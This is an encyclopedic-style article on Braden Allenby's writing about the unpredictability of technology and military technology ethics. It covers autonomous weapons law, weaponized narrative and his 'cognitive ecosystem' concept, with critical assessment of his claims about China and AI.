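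The reviewer for Times Higher Education found the historical examples good and the lessons "rather banal", and compared the authors to Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that planners can never know enough to plan well. The comparison fits their account of the problem, but Hayek would not have shared their advice that governments intervene early and often. The reviewer also noticed that the book left out the work of the authors' ASU colleagues, who were using focus groups and science cafes to get people's reactions to enhancement scenarios. The omission was odd because the book recommends playing with scenarios. The reviewer dismissed the colleagues' work as market research for an enhanced future.

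The review also criticized Allenby and Sarewitz for never saying whether they want a transhuman future. Allenby more or less accepted this in the *Slate* debate, where he wrote that he was not calling the changes good or bad, only saying that "it's already here".

### Do the levels predict anything?

People can know that a technology has Level III effects without knowing what those effects will be. Allenby doubted that Gottlieb Daimler looked at his new engine in 1885 and worried about climate change or Middle Eastern oil. He and Sarewitz argue that effects at this level can't be predicted. They think ignorance is a permanent part of life with powerful technology and that better research can't eliminate it.

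This is consistent, but it goes too far. In 1896, eleven years after Daimler's engine, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by several degrees. He was thinking mainly of coal, and expected the warming to be slow and rather pleasant. Nobody then could have predicted the politics of oil. It seems that people can sometimes roughly predict the physical effects of a Level III change but can hardly predict its social effects at all.

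Allenby's 2009 paper offers a better tool for analyzing complexity than the three levels in *The Techno-Human Condition*, because it separates four kinds of complexity that the levels mix together. A system can have many parts, its parts can interact in new ways, or it can be so large that no discipline covers it. The fourth kind, "wicked" complexity, arises because people change their behavior when they learn about the system they live in. For example, a forecast of next year's house prices can change those prices.

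They are still useful for checking what evidence supports. A trial finding that a drug improves memory is evidence about memory, but not evidence that schools would be better if every pupil took the drug. People in the enhancement debate sometimes argue as though it were both.

### Advice for a particular choice

Suppose a government must decide whether to license such a drug for healthy adults. Following the book, it might let a small group use the drug for two years, listen to people who would refuse it, watch what happens to their jobs, and be ready to withdraw the license. This approach is sensible and more definite than the charge of banality suggests. But it leaves open how bad the results must be to justify withdrawing the drug, which might be hard to do once employers expected people to take it.

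The advice is firmer for genetic changes that children would inherit. These are hard to reverse, so a preference for keeping options open is a reason to wait. But waiting conflicts with Allenby's warning about competitors, and none of the 11 recommendations resolves that conflict.

Allenby replied, in part, that a general discussion can't cover the details of each technology, and that each one "has its own charms and snares". He later added, in Slate's *how technology is changing our choices and values* (2015), that no real choice is made with full information. Both points are true, though a regulator with partial information still has to choose. Allenby also tried more detailed work. CSPO lists an assessment of the social effects of factory-grown meat that he published with Carolyn Mattick and Jameson Wetmore in 2015, years before anyone could buy the product.

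Lake thought values were missing. Allenby and Sarewitz write that "what we believe most deeply, we must distrust most strongly". She sympathized, but feared that officials who took this literally would have no basis for resisting the market. Allenby and Sarewitz's trust in democratic argument partly answers her concern, since citizens can distrust their own beliefs and still vote on them. This works only if some citizens are still willing to defend their beliefs in argument.

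## Military technology, weaponized narrative and AI

Allenby doubted that a country would turn down an enhancement its rivals might adopt, and the pressure to keep up is strongest in war. In 2009 he became founding chair of the Consortium for Emerging Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security (CETMONS). Ethics centers at ASU, Case Western Reserve University and the US Naval Academy created the consortium to study the ethics and law of new weapons.

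Allenby thought nobody in government was doing this work. In *Organization analyzes how new war weapons will impact society* (2009), ASU's announcement of the consortium, he explained that the military focuses on how a technology works in battle and pays less attention to its effects in civilian life. For example, an insect-sized robot used to spy on an enemy could later be used to spy on neighbors. If the public turned against such robots, the military might lose a tool it needed.

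The researchers split into ten groups, on subjects such as robots, genetics, nonlethal weapons and "enhanced warfighters". The enhancement group looked at ways to keep soldiers awake longer and even to stop them from aging. Allenby asked whether the army would have to "de-enhance" them after the war. By April 2011 the members included researchers from Notre Dame, Rutgers and the Air Force Academy, and senior people from the Pentagon and the weapons maker General Dynamics, according to the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Group Joins Military Technology Consortium* (2011). Such members know which weapons are coming but are unlikely to recommend giving up many of them.

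The program for a 2014 CETMONS conference at Case Western lists sessions on robots, cyber warfare, military genomics and nonlethal weapons, with a members' meeting the next day. In *What you need to know about this age of civilizational conflict*, a notice of a 2022 interview, ASU's Fulton Schools of Engineering still credited Allenby with a "leading role" in the consortium. It is unclear whether CETMONS is active today.

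### New weapons and the laws of war

The laws of war cover when a country may start a war, how it may fight and how it should settle matters afterward. In *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, Allenby (2013) reminded his audience that a country usually must have been attacked, or face the threat of attack, before it may go to war. It must also have tried everything else first, and its response must be proportionate.

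Cyberattacks make these conditions hard to apply. At a CETMONS workshop in Monterey, California, John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School pointed out that retaliation should match the damage, but that it is often difficult or impossible to tell who carried out a cyberattack. Drones make it unclear where the battlefield ends, because a crew near Las Vegas can fire on targets in Iraq. Allenby and Carolyn Mattick, his co-author on factory-grown meat, argued that the 20th-century definition of war no longer fits and that war needs new rules, according to ASU News' *Rewriting the rules of war*.

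Allenby developed the subject in two books. He edited *The Applied Ethics of Emerging Military and Security Technologies* (2015), a collection that opens with his chapter on what new technologies mean for just war theory. *Future Conflict and Emerging Technologies* followed in 2016.

By 2022 he was saying that the West was already in a "civilizational conflict", in which opponents attack a whole society and its infrastructure. He told Civil Engineering that year that America's adversaries see no line between civilian and military targets. But an enemy who attacks civilians may be breaking the laws of war, so this doesn't show that those laws are out of date. His case is stronger for hostile acts too small or too hard to trace to count as an armed attack, because the old rules give little guidance on them.

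He also advised civil engineers to stop trying to keep every attacker out of a system and to assume that some will get in, so that good design and trained operators can limit the damage. He wanted basic cybersecurity to be a condition of an engineer's license, though he accepted that replacing a length of pipe might require almost none of it. His example was a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, where he said an alert operator had caught an attempt to poison the supply with lye. The FBI said in 2023 that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, so someone at the plant may have caused the incident by mistake, but the safeguards he recommended would help in either case.

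### Robots that decide to kill

In the 2011 paper *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, Marchant, Allenby and colleagues from CETMONS's robotics group discussed weapons that can kill without human control. Military robots keep people out of danger and let one soldier do the work of several. Armies have reasons to leave more of the decision to the machine, because a robot that needs instructions is of little use once the enemy jams its radio link, and a human may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. The US Navy's Phalanx gun could already find, track and fire at a target by itself.

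The paper also makes a moral case for such robots, based on the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist and one of its 11 authors. A soldier who can't tell whether a man is armed may shoot first to save himself, but a robot can wait because it doesn't need to protect itself. It will not panic, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, perhaps partly because the crew interpreted new information to fit what they already expected. Designers might be able to build a robot without that weakness.

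These are reasons to think that robots could one day behave better than soldiers, which is all the paper claims. The record of existing weapons is less encouraging, because a machine that feels no fear can still misidentify its target. The paper lists the Patriot missile battery among systems that already worked without direct supervision. In 2003 Patriots in Iraq mistook a British plane and an American one for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

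It is also hard to say who would be guilty if a robot committed a war crime. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found serious difficulties with each. Gary Marchant and his colleagues took no side on this. They reviewed the options for oversight, from military policy and codes of conduct to a treaty, without recommending any one of them. Marchant, the lead author, said they were not calling for a ban, according to ASU News' *Article by law professor looks at implications of lethal autonomous military robots*.

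Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous robots could not comply with the laws of war. The organization's *Making the Case* (2016) urged governments to preemptively ban weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control.

Supporters of a ban also argue that governments must act before such weapons prove useful, because it will be hard to make anyone give them up afterward. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, sets out this argument but rejects the ban, arguing that its supporters exaggerate the danger and underestimate what regulation could do.

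The argument for acting early fits Allenby's view of rivalry. If competition makes a useful weapon almost impossible to stop, the best time to stop it is before anyone knows how useful it is. Marchant and colleagues thought armies would eventually deploy autonomous robots, but a treaty can do some good even if important countries stay out. They noted that the treaty against antipersonnel mines led many countries to destroy their stocks, even though the United States, China and Russia had not joined. The comparison is imperfect because those three countries are among the most able to build autonomous weapons.

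On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to write the rules and that governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Informal measures have come faster, as the 2011 paper suggested they could. Governments in the same talks endorsed 11 guiding principles in 2019, but these are so general that countries can still build many of the weapons they want.

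### Weaponized narrative

Allenby also thought a country could lose a conflict in which nobody fired a shot. In January 2017, he and Joel Garreau, a former *Washington Post* journalist who taught at ASU's law school, introduced the term "weaponized narrative" in the Defense One article *Weaponized Narrative Is the New Battlespace*. They meant the use of stories to undermine an opponent's civilization, identity and will by spreading confusion and division.

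The definition of weaponized narrative excludes advertising and propaganda that a government aims at its own people, as Allenby explained in *The Age of Weaponized Narrative, or, Where Have You Gone, Walter Cronkite?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Some stories are both weaponized narrative and domestic propaganda. Russia's description of eastern Ukraine as part of a greater Russia helped prepare the invasion and also flattered Russians at home.

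That spring the two men set up the Weaponized Narrative Initiative at ASU's Center on the Future of War, working with the think tank New America. They planned to study such campaigns and find ways to counter them, according to ASU News (2017).

In their account of how a campaign works, people who face more information than they can handle retreat to a simple story about who they are. They trust others who believe the story and treat outsiders as enemies, so contrary facts only make them defend it harder. An attacker can then feed each group more of what it already believes and let the groups fight each other.

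In *White Paper on Weaponized Narrative* (Allenby, 2017), Allenby raised the objection that propaganda is old. He mentioned British posters from the First World War about Germans bayoneting Belgian babies, and he granted that Americans had been as divided before. He replied that several trends had come together, including faster media, AI and a better understanding of how people make decisions. He also conceded that Russia was only exploiting divisions in America that it had not created.

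Whether these campaigns change what people do is much less certain. Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) reviewed the research in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* and found "scant empirical evidence" that such campaigns significantly influence behavior. For example, there is little consistent long-term data on whether people who see disinformation vote differently afterward. The first large studies of AI-generated material also suggest only modest effects.

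Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after intelligence revealed a months-long influence campaign for a pro-Russian candidate. Lahmann and colleagues accept that Russia ran an intensive campaign on TikTok, but many Romanians were already angry about the economy and saw the main parties as corrupt, so nobody can say how they would have voted without the videos.

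Wood (2026), in *Weaponized narratives*, offers a four-stage psychological theory of how such stories gain influence. The theory could guide better experiments, but it does not measure what any campaign achieved.

Allenby knew that experts disagreed about the 2016 American election and the Brexit vote. He dismissed this too quickly as "beside the point", because technology that could manipulate individual voters would arrive soon if it had not already. His evidence included white supremacists in Charlottesville, Virginia, chanting "Russia is our friend!", which shows that they liked Russia but not that a Russian campaign had persuaded them. His concession about existing divisions has held up better, since Lahmann and colleagues also report that people mostly accept new information when it fits what they already believe.

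Allenby wanted quick protection against individual attacks, followed by support for reliable news media and work on the divisions that attackers exploit. In the long run, he wanted new institutions and a revived American Dream. Better news and less social division would be worth having even if foreign campaigns turn out to have little effect. Censorship is harder to justify when the evidence that these campaigns work is so thin, and Lahmann and colleagues warn that automated systems for countering them could restrict citizens' own speech.

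He was less consistent about whether to retaliate. In January 2017 he and Garreau urged the United States to use weaponized narrative itself. By June he thought that responding in kind would generally be inadequate, yet he suggested supporting satirical comics in Eastern Europe that ridicule Vladimir Putin, a tactic that at least closely resembles what he was warning against.

### The cognitive ecosystem

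Allenby came to see disinformation as part of a larger change in where thinking happens. In slides from May 2016, Allenby (2016), in *The Technological Context of Cybersecurity*, proposed that AI should stand for "Alien Intelligence", because machines would not need the mental shortcuts that evolution gave people. (Language models learn from human writing, and they have since turned out to reproduce quite a few of those shortcuts.)

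Allenby set out the main argument in "5G, AI, and big data" (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and at greater length in "World Wide Weird" (2021), in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He defined cognition by its functions, including perceiving, learning, reasoning, remembering and communicating, whereas dictionaries define it as something that happens in a mind. By his definition, people and machines can carry out cognition together without any one of them performing every function.

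His best example comes from Edwin Hutchins, who watched a naval crew find their ship's position in the 1980s, before GPS. One sailor took a bearing, others recorded and plotted it, and the charts and instruments contained knowledge from earlier generations. The crew got the right answer although no one person did the whole calculation.

Allenby argued that the same thing now happens around the world, in what he called the cognitive ecosystem. He divided it into three overlapping domains:

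- **The data economy** collects, refines and sells data from phones, cars, cameras and payments.
- **Cognitive infrastructure** supplies the functions of cognition, such as sensors to perceive, computer memory to remember and AI to solve problems.
- **Institutional and services infrastructure** includes the social media companies and fields such as behavioral economics and neuroscience.

(His figures for its size are rough. He put the number of sensors at a trillion in 2019 and at a billion in 2021, and since he also counted at least 25 billion connected objects, the larger number is presumably closer.)

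The comparison with the ship is imperfect because the global system has no single task, whereas the crew had one and could check their answer by looking for the coast. It is therefore hard to say what thinking well or badly would mean for the global system. The idea is still useful as a warning that a sensible rule for one part may have bad effects elsewhere.

Allenby contrasted two systems to show how much the parts can differ. General Electric puts sensors in its jet engines and uses machine learning to predict faults. Emirates used the data to cut unscheduled maintenance by 50 percent and keep engines on the wing 20 percent longer. GE controls the system, and everyone knows what it is for.

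Driverless cars also learn from shared data, but insurers, regulators, passengers and children on bicycles all affect what happens. Allenby thought nobody could know whether the result would be safer roads, mass unemployment or the end of suburbs. The difference is real but less fixed than he suggested, because a company can put boundaries around an open-ended system, at least at first. Waymo, the driverless-car company, has since carried paying passengers in several American cities, opening one mapped area at a time.

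He used the same reasoning against a Pentagon advisory board's principle that technical experts should be able to understand what a military AI is doing. AI is most useful where events are too fast or complicated for people, so he thought the principle "may well be doomed from the start". In an undated post for the ASU College of Law, he conceded that it might work for small, self-contained systems. He may be right that the military will find the principle hard to keep, but if nobody can understand how a weapon chooses its targets, that is also a good reason not to use the weapon.

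The danger Allenby described in these essays is that people lose track of a system they are part of. He left motivation, goals and ethics mostly to the humans in that system, and did not discuss an AI that pursues goals its makers never intended.

### Who runs the roads?

Chester and Allenby (2023), in *Infrastructure and the cognitive ecosystem*, gave a more everyday example of the idea. A highway agency monitors traffic with cameras and with detectors buried in some of its roads, while Google and Apple use data from millions of phones. The companies' mapping apps now direct a large and growing share of drivers. The agency still owns the roads, but the companies increasingly decide how people use them, and they choose whether to save drivers time or fuel.

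This is probably the clearest case for the cognitive ecosystem, because anyone who has followed an app down a side street has seen it. But public agencies keep more power than the example suggests, since a town that can't rewrite the app can still change its streets. In 2018 Leonia, New Jersey, closed side streets to nonresidents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them.

In 2021, Allenby advised making incremental fixes to immediate problems while making people and institutions more adaptable. He did not expect antitrust cases to stop social media from dividing society. The 2023 paper turns this advice into specific recommendations. Infrastructure agencies should watch for technologies that could disrupt their work, cooperate across departments and organize themselves so their parts are easy to rearrange. Engineering schools should regularly review whether to keep each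 thing they teach, and every course should cover AI and cybersecurity. The paper appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release, and the speed of that change is a good argument for the advice. But agencies that supply water and power also need to be dependable, and constant reorganization can make them less so.

### Two claims about China

Allenby's main example of a government using the cognitive ecosystem was China's social credit system. In the 2021 essay he described it as combining everything from jaywalking to unpaid debts into one number for each person. He wrote that where the system was in effect, this number could determine whether someone boarded a train, got a loan or went to college. He acknowledged that the system was at an early stage.

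Specialists in Chinese law, such as Jeremy Daum of Yale, dispute that a single score exists. The national system consists largely of separate records and blacklists, and much of it concerns companies. A person who defies a court judgment may be barred from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities have tried giving residents points, but under local rules and mostly with small effects.

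This weakens his argument, because he presented the system as proof that a state could combine all this data. He also called it far cheaper than the East German secret police, who needed 90,000 full-time employees to watch 16 million people, but he gave no figure for the Chinese system's cost.

He also claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, mainly limits the data available to train Western AI and so gives China "a significant advantage". Events have not borne this out. In late 2026 the strongest public models came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone could download were Chinese and some months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led that group on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

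It is an imperfect test, because American limits on chip exports also held back Chinese companies, and the privacy law may well have hurt companies in Europe. But the mechanism was also doubtful, because language models learn mostly from text and computer code, and records of debts and jaywalking would add little. The claim is more plausible for facial recognition, where street cameras supply the kind of data the software needs. China also passed a broad privacy law in August 2021, a few months after his essay appeared.
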